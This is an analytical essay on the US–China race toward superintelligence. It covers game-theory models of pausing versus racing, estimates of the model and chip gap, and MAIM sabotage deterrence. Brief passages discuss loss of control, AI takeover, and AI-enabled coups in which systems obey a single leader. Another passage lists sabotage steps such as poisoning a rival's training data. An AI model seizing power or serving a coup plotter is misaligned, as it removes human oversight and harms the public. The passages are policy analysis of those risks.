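The models so far give each country only two choices, but a developer can also be more or less careful. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let several teams choose their own level of precaution. As described in *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

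Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more enmity it feels towards the other teams, the less it values a rival's safe victory, from 1 (as good as winning itself) with no enmity to 0 (as bad as a disaster) with complete enmity.

Suppose two complete enemies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and both know it. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it will take nearly any risk to win. To win, the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.7. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so the stronger team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

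This is the racing side's safety argument in its simplest form: a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that danger grows with enmity and with the number of teams, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Holding China back could therefore improve safety by increasing America's lead, but reduce it by increasing enmity between the two countries.

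Their most surprising finding is that danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the example, the stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.2 because it knows exactly how close its rival is, and it might be more careful if it didn't know. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that information can also help, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Those who learn that they are close reduce safety precautions. Inspectors and outside evaluators could therefore make a close race more dangerous if they revealed how capable each side's AI was, as well as whether each side was following the rules.

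### When a pause is in a country's own interest

In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues extended this work to ask when a country would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and their paper had not yet gone through peer review. They use five variables:

- **Δ** is the leader's advantage in capability. It is 0 when the countries are level.
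- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
- **C** is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, so a C of 2 means a loss twice as large as the gain from winning.
- **σ** is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the lead decides who wins.
- **s** is the safety level. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins.

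If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as gaining 1 − s, or 0.15, in capability. With σ at 0.1, a country level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the rival pauses.

A country's expected payoff, where s′ is its rival's safety level, is:

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

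The first bracket is what the country gets if it wins, allowing for the chance that it loses control of its AI. The second is what it gets if its rival wins, in which case its safety depends on how careful the rival was.

For two level countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if C is 1. Each country expects 0.50 from a joint pause, 0.57 from racing alone, 0.28 from a joint race and 0.06 from pausing alone. If C is 2, the game becomes a trust dilemma. Racing alone is then worth only 0.45, so neither country would break a joint pause. But a joint race is worth 0.13 and pausing alone is worth −0.06, so each would still race if it expected the other to.

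### Four thresholds

Roussel and colleagues work out how high C must be before a country prefers to pause. The leader and the follower each have two thresholds, one for joining a rival's pause and one for pausing while the rival races. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing improves a country's chances.

- A country joins a pause if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.
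- It pauses alone if C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

With s at 0.85, σ at 0.1 and W at 1, B is 1.5. If the countries are level, q is 0.5 for both. If one has a lead of 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the follower has 12%. The formulas then give these thresholds for C:

| | Countries level | Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Follower, behind by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
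| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.59 | −0.38 | 3.56 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little by cutting corners. Its first threshold is negative, so it would join a pause even if losing control were no worse than losing the race. The follower is more tempted to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It will be deterred only if losing control is considerably worse than losing the race.

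Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations, which they call "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. A lead of 0.2 changes which world the countries are in.

| C | Countries level | One country ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
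| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a C of 2, a lead therefore breaks a joint pause that would have been stable between evenly matched countries, but it doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely. The follower has a 38% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is just under 6%. Two evenly matched countries would face no risk if they paused together and a 15% risk if they raced. The lead would be safer if the chance of them racing were above 38%.

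At a C of 4, the lead makes a joint pause the only equilibrium. The leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, prefers to pause too. This is good news for people who want a lead in order to slow down, because the leader doesn't need to trust the follower. But Roussel and colleagues take the lead as given and don't count the time or goodwill a country uses up in getting it.

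A lead can also be too large for an agreement to work. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The follower can threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which offers China a deal once America is sure to win. By then, China's threat to resume racing would give America little reason to keep its word.

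A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold for evenly matched countries falls from 1.59 to 0.81 and the second from 8.86 to 5.91. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers the second threshold further, to 2.16, and the first to 0.76, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less. σ measures how much luck affects who builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it.

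### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Lowering s to make racing more dangerous also increases a racing country's boost in capability, because the formulas use s for both danger and speed. If the risk is 30% instead of 15%, the boost also doubles and the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.86 to 21.27, so the greater danger counts in favor of racing. If only the danger doubled, the threshold would fall to 3.06.

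Both countries also have the same C, as they do in RAND's model. Suppose instead that neither country leads, and that America puts C at 4 and China puts it at 1. China will race whatever America does, and America will race too, because 4 is well below 8.86. A campaign that convinced only the American government would therefore fail to prevent the race. If America had a lead of 0.2, it would pause, but China would still race.

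The game has only two players and each makes one choice, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder. They also treat each country as a single actor, although an American president has elections to win. Their game ends when the first superintelligence appears, even though the losing country might later build another.

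They argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, citing open letters, polls and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is weak evidence about the governments that would have to pause. The C that matters is the cost American and Chinese leaders perceive, and President Trump has dismissed the fear of AI.

### What the two sides would change

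Much of the dispute over China is about which numbers to use in these formulas. The racing side wants to increase Δ. People who fear permanent Chinese domination put W close to 1, and if they think such domination would be nearly as bad as extinction, they also put C close to 0. People who consider extinction far worse than any defeat put C much higher. Those who expect a race to end in loss of control would give a racing country an s far below 0.85.

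The models can show which combinations of beliefs are consistent, but they can't settle these disagreements. With the numbers used here, someone who accepts the 15% risk and puts C at 10 should want America to pause even if China is level and racing. To favour racing, that person would have to change at least one of the numbers or reject the model.

One reason to reject it is how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, a country that pauses keeps developing AI with every precaution, may still reach superintelligence first, and has no chance of losing control of it. This is closer to the careful development Amodei wants than to the halt MIRI drafted. The model also assumes that a careful developer can, at least some of the time, solve alignment before a reckless rival finishes.

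If alignment takes decades, a country that refuses to build superintelligence until it is safe has almost no chance of beating a rival that races, and it still faces the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe. With W at 1 in the same formula, pausing alone would never be worthwhile, however large C was, as in RAND's model. Both countries could still do better by halting together than by racing, but each would have to be confident that the other had stopped.

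## How large the American lead is and whether it can be held

The leader's advantage is a single number in the formal models, but in practice people estimate America's lead from tests of AI models and counts of chips, which give very different impressions. Tests in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap in chips is far larger. In one forecast, Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power that year as Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker.

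### The gap between models

Evaluators measure how far a Chinese model lags by giving it a set of tests, finding an American model with similar scores, and counting the months between the two release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a wider range of skills for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, and its researcher Alexander Barry uses a version of that index for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most of the Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

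| Measured by | Models | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to hacking | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
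| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

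The gap looks smaller on tests whose questions are public. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included unpublished tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

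Percentages can mislead even more, because a test can't measure much of the difference between the best models when they get most of its questions right. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the gap had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of questions and puzzles called LiveBench. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites another index on which the leading American model has 65 points and the leading Chinese one has 47.

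CAISI's method handles this better. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, and every 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

The lag measures how long ago America had what China has now, which may differ from the time China needs to match America's newest model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well short of the best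 American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking part of a web browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and companies in either country may have stronger models they haven't released at all. An intelligence explosion would start with models that companies use internally, so public measurements may miss the part of the lead that matters most.

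### The gap in chips

Anthropic forecast in a May 2026 paper that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the same figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) after comparing the two companies' plans for new chips. The figures depend on both companies keeping to those plans.

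Nvidia's chips are also much faster than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, a speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei would need roughly 18 to 25 of its chips to match the speed of one Rubin. But Rubin moves data to and from memory only about five times as fast as the Ascend, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. China's disadvantage may therefore be smaller in using AI than in training it.

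Anthropic also cites a study estimating that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens the rules on Chinese access to American chips. That is less than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei, presumably because China also has other domestic chips and American chips it has already obtained.

Other estimates are much lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that America had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify and China had 15%, a fivefold gap. Their survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and could easily have missed Chinese ones. Parrack's estimate of the gap for leading laboratories is lower still, at 3.5 times.

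These figures don't necessarily conflict. Huawei's output in one year doesn't count the chips China has imported, smuggled or rented abroad. And if China puts a larger share of its chips in a few laboratories than America does, those laboratories can stay closer to their American rivals than China as a whole does to America. Comparing laboratories is more useful for judging who will train the best model, and comparing countries for judging who can use AI more widely in factories and armed forces.

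Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China's other strengths won't make up for its lack of chips soon. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and training a model also takes chips. China also produces many AI researchers, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead America would need to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer.

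### How a lead leaks

America has far more chips than China, but its models are not years ahead, partly because a follower gets much of what the leader discovers without having to do the research itself.

Stealing the leader's model would be the quickest way to catch up. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte if each fills one byte, which fits on a portable drive. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal such a file. A successful thief would have the leader's best model at once, however long the lead had been, but would still need chips to run many copies of it and to train its successor. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably start to fall behind again until it stole another model.

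Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It has accused Moonshot in particular, which had not publicly responded by July 2026, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Distillation copies only what a model's answers reveal, and it can't begin until the follower can use the model. A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but then the company gives up the revenue from selling access.

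China gets access to restricted American chips too. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law didn't prevent this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

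The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, then postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the crackdown on distillation also works, the magazine expects the lag to reach about nine months. That would still be less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

Knowledge is the hardest part of the lead to protect. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and laboratories in both countries have built on it since. Secrecy offers limited protection, because a rival learns a great deal from seeing that something works. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its method, so American laboratories could learn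 from China in turn.

### Whether a lead compounds

Anthropic argues that a lead in compute should grow by itself. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments and find better training methods, which let it get more out of every chip. As AI does more of the research, the laboratory with the best model will also be able to do the best research. If this is right, leaks will matter less each year.

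A lead can become more valuable without becoming longer. Suppose China follows the same path as America, six months behind. If AI's ability doubles every six months, America's best AI is always twice as capable as China's. If an intelligence explosion shortens the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead makes America's best AI 64 times as capable. America would have a much greater military advantage, but still only six months to spend on safety. The lead would grow in months only if China took longer over each stage than America did.

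America's extra chips could widen its lead. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If that had been true since 2023 and nothing had leaked, the lag would have grown by almost six months every year. But Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and open-weight models were only four months behind in 2026. Leaks and the skill of Chinese researchers seem to have offset most of the American advantage so far.

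The past may be a poor guide once AI does most of the research. Chinese laboratories have been able to use American models to speed up their own work, according to Anthropic. If an American company kept its best model for its own research, its rivals could neither use it nor distil it. But the leader may slow down as discoveries get harder, while followers can still copy the easier ones. A few years of measurements might show which effect is stronger, though China would also see if America were pulling away for good.

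### Why a rival might attack the leader

A country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act while it still can. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen power shifts caused by uneven growth as a cause of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this idea to AI. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

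China and America would each have a reason to stop the other's superintelligence project, whether they expected the other to keep control of the system or lose it. This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend on how hard alignment is.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly drastic responses:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model disappoints.
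3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. If that fails, the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals can already threaten to sabotage an attempt to build superintelligence, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. It opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals wouldn't let one succeed. To make the threat more stable, it recommends that governments explain to one another in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could also show a nervous rival that a data centre was doing ordinary work. America could then keep a lead in everyday AI but couldn't safely turn it into a monopoly on superintelligence.

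### Whether the threat would work

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival would have to judge from outside when ordinary AI development had become a bid for dominance. It could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If a project had backups or several sites, sabotage might also only delay it.

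Abecassis thinks MAIM would need changes before it could deter anybody. A government has to know which action will bring an attack, and its rival has to notice that action in time to respond. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a rival that waited for it to begin might respond too late, so the threat of attack would have to cover earlier stages of development. The more development it covered, the closer it would come to the halt MIRI wants, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

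In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a country faces retaliation if it attacks first, but under MAIM it could be attacked without having attacked anyone. A nuclear power might well respond to such an attack with force, so an attempt to prevent AI dominance could start the war that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

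Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. Their argument is reasonable for measures short of bombing, because a president who sees a fair chance of losing a trillion-dollar project may prefer to negotiate, even if nobody can say exactly what would trigger an attack. It is less convincing for bombing, where a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

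Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, have studied when a government might launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI project. It would have to expect a very large shift in power, believe that an attack would delay the project long enough to matter, and think it could bear the consequences. They consider such an attack unlikely in most circumstances, though not impossible. The nuclear age offers some support for this view, since American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, although China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that attacked an American AI project today would be attacking a country that could.

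Secret sabotage seems more likely, because hacking a training run to ruin it is much less risky than bombing a data centre. But if the victim mistakes the damage for an ordinary failure, the sabotage won't deter it from trying again. Tampering could also hurt both countries, because corrupting the training data to make a model less capable might make it less controllable instead.

As Katzke and Futerman argue, better security can make an attack more tempting. If America secured its data centres against Chinese spies and then used its lead to pause for safety, it would have a reason to show China that the pause was real. That would mean letting Chinese inspectors or instruments into those same data centres.

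## Comparing a Chinese victory with a loss of control

Even if America knew exactly how long its lead was, it would still have to decide how much risk of losing control to accept in order to stop China from winning. People who agree on every fact can disagree about this because they may differ on how bad each outcome would be.

If China's AI had goals of its own, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control along with everyone else. The comparison is therefore between extinction and a world led by the party with the help of AI that obeys it.

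### How a dictatorship could become permanent

No dictatorship has lasted forever. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to three forces. Foreign armies can defeat them, as they defeated Nazi Germany 12 years after the Nazis took power. Opponents at home can undermine them. A regime may also soften or collapse when its leader changes, as the Soviet Union did a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

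AI could weaken all three. A country with far better weapons needn't fear foreign armies. As for opponents at home, Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI companions that had known people for years could talk many of them into loyalty. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds that robot soldiers and police could obey a single leader perfectly, which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts.

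AI could also solve a dictator's succession problem, because he could instruct it to continue his policies after his death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Unlike a human guard, whose loyalty may waver over thirty years, each new copy would be as loyal as the first.

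Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI in this way, because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human enforcers couldn't manage alone.

Xinjiang is good evidence that the party would use better tools at home, but weaker evidence of how it would treat other countries. A government can be autocratic without being aggressive abroad, and Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone even with superintelligence. He doesn't want to rely on that, which is reasonable if other countries would have no way to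 resist.

Aschenbrenner says he fears dictators partly because they have worse values than Americans. He also doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can experiment and correct their mistakes. By that standard, even a fairly kind permanent dictatorship would be a disaster, because nobody could undo its errors.

### Whether it would last

A Chinese victory might not be permanent. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. But this estimate covers every possible future, including those without very powerful AI. The chance would be much higher if China already had an obedient superintelligence and a decisive advantage over its rivals, because it would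 have overcome most of the obstacles that make the estimate so low.

The estimate is also very uncertain. *David Althaus's Shortform* quotes the same article as giving odds of 1 in 30,000, about a hundredth of the present figure. Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely than that to control a significant part of humanity's future.

In 2008, long before today's AI, the economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours also cites, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought the chance would be only 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, but 25% if a single country remained. So Caplan's fear applies to anyone who takes over the world, including America.

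It also applies to a halt that needs a powerful world authority to monitor everyone's computers. MIRI's draft would be less dangerous in this respect than Aschenbrenner's plan, because it would leave two powerful countries independent, while his would leave one country that no other could resist.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A dictator controls officials partly by threatening them, and threats such as prison don't work on AI systems. AI would also put many people out of work, and the regime would have to deal with their anger.

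This objection mostly assumes that alignment fails. If AI did what the regime intended, the regime wouldn't need to threaten it and could use it to monitor the unemployed. Anyone who fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship therefore has to believe that Chinese developers could align a very powerful system, even in a race. That belief is hard to reconcile with the view that almost any American project would lose control of its AI.

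### Why extinction may be worse

Extinction would be permanent and would kill everyone, including everyone in China. Under a dictatorship, people would still have friends and raise children, and they might benefit from medicines invented by AI. A later ruler might also be kinder. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who made a similar judgment when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

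80,000 Hours disagrees. It says stable totalitarianism would be as bad as extinction or even worse, because millions or billions of people would live in terrible conditions with very little hope of escape.

A person's view depends partly on whose lives they have in mind. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably consider extinction much worse, since most people would rather live under the Chinese government than die. Someone who thinks mainly about the people who could live over the next million years may consider the two outcomes closer, because a permanent tyranny would ruin those lives and extinction would prevent them. Their judgment depends almost entirely on whether the tyranny is permanent, since a dictatorship that fell after 200 years would be a small loss compared with extinction.

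Governments may rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity's survival is also a threat to every nation's survival. But a government may accept the risk to humanity if it thinks defeat by a rival is more likely, as Washington does in Katzke and Futerman's example. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's work to argue that governments failed to deal with existential threats in the twentieth century because they put their nations' security before humanity's.

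### What winning could do to America

The racing side usually compares a Chinese victory with an American-led world that stays free. But American leaders could also use AI to replace human enforcers. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. For example, a president could have military AI systems built to obey only him, or a company's leaders could secretly build loyalty to themselves into the systems they sold to the government.

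One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* notes that a successful coup would be a sign that alignment was working, since the AI would have seized power and then handed it to the plotters. But they think a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the means of seizing power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If that is right, a race that tempts someone to attempt a coup also increases the risk of losing control.

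America could become less free without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have had to restrain themselves because they depend on their populations. If AI did most of the work and ran most of the government, officials could ignore the public much more easily. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarianism don't correspond neatly to the type of regime. These features include centralised databases, the merging of civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight, none of which requires very advanced AI.

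Amodei accepts much of this. He puts democracies second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party, and includes AI companies further down. He fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons. America has elections and independent courts, so the same technology is probably less likely to produce a tyranny there than in China. That is a good reason to prefer an American victory, but the remaining risk of tyranny in America still counts against racing.

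Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need to refuse some of its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Alignment alone wouldn't ensure this. The developers would have to want a system that sometimes disobeyed them, and somebody would have to decide when it should disobey.

An American victory also wouldn't automatically protect the people of China. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime could entrench itself with technology bought, copied or stolen from the country that invented it. Amodei worries about a world of rival blocs in which each government represses its own people, and he would use a lead by democracies to limit such abuses. While it lasted, a halt would keep the most powerful tools from both governments, although China would still have the surveillance it uses now.

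### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are illustrations. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and a good outcome as a loss of 0, and that every loss of control ends in extinction. The choice between racing and holding back then depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that racing ends in a loss of control.
- **q** is the chance that China builds superintelligence if America holds back.
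- **k** is the chance that China then loses control of it.
- **c** is the loss if China keeps control and wins.

Suppose losing control of AI counts as a loss of 100, and a Chinese victory in which China keeps control of its AI counts as a loss of c. If America races, it loses control with probability p, so the expected loss is 100p. If America holds back, China wins with probability q and then loses control with probability k, so the expected loss is q × [100k + (1 − k)c]. America should race if the expected loss from racing is smaller.

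If q is 40%, k is 30% and c is 50, holding back has an expected loss of 0.4 × (30 + 35), or 26. America should then race if the chance of losing control is below 26%. A person might choose 50 for c because they think that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, that a Chinese victory has a 50% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship, and that a temporary one would do negligible harm by comparison.

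With k still at 30%, the highest risk of losing control at which racing is worthwhile is:

| Chance that China goes ahead (q) | Chinese victory counts as 10 | Counts as 50 | Counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 40% | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| 80% | 30% | 52% | 80% |

Suppose two people who are moderately worried about alignment both think that a race has a 25% chance of ending in a loss of control and that China has a 40% chance of going ahead. One thinks a Chinese victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction, so she would accept at most a 15% risk of losing control and wants America to hold back. The other thinks it would be just as bad as extinction, so he would accept a risk of up to 40% and wants to race. If he thought it was twice as bad, he would accept up to 68%.

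People with stronger beliefs about alignment don't have this disagreement. In every case in the table, someone who puts the risk at 90% should hold back and someone who puts it at 5% should race.

But the table assumes racing leads either to a loss of control or to a good outcome. Suppose instead that, even if people keep control, a race has a 20% chance of ending in a Chinese victory and a 10% chance of ending in an equally bad dictatorship in America. With q at 40%, the highest acceptable risk falls to between 12% and 14%, however bad the dictatorship is on the table's scale. Both people in the example should then want America to hold back.

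The man who considers dictatorship as bad as extinction changes his mind because racing no longer does much to prevent dictatorship. Holding back gives a 28% chance of dictatorship and a 12% chance of extinction, while racing gives about 22% and 25%. Racing would therefore raise the risk of extinction by 13 percentage points to lower the risk of dictatorship by about 6.

If he thought China had an 80% chance of going ahead, he should still race, because his limit would be about 71% even with the added danger of dictatorship. The woman should also race, but only narrowly, with a limit of 27%. An agreement that made China less likely to go ahead could lead both to decide against racing, even if their views about alignment and dictatorship stayed the same.

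## Whether China would restrain its own frontier AI

The chance that China would build superintelligence if America held back depends on whether China is trying to build it now and whether its government would stop Chinese companies from building it later. A government with little interest in superintelligence today could still refuse to rule it out.

### Whether China is racing now

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race is largely an American story. Rendall and two colleagues support this view with what outsiders can observe. They don't see in AI the level of secrecy of the nuclear arms race, when governments hid their work and guarded the technology closely. They also note that much of the American lobbying about China comes from technology companies. In earlier arms races too, groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated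 foreign threats.

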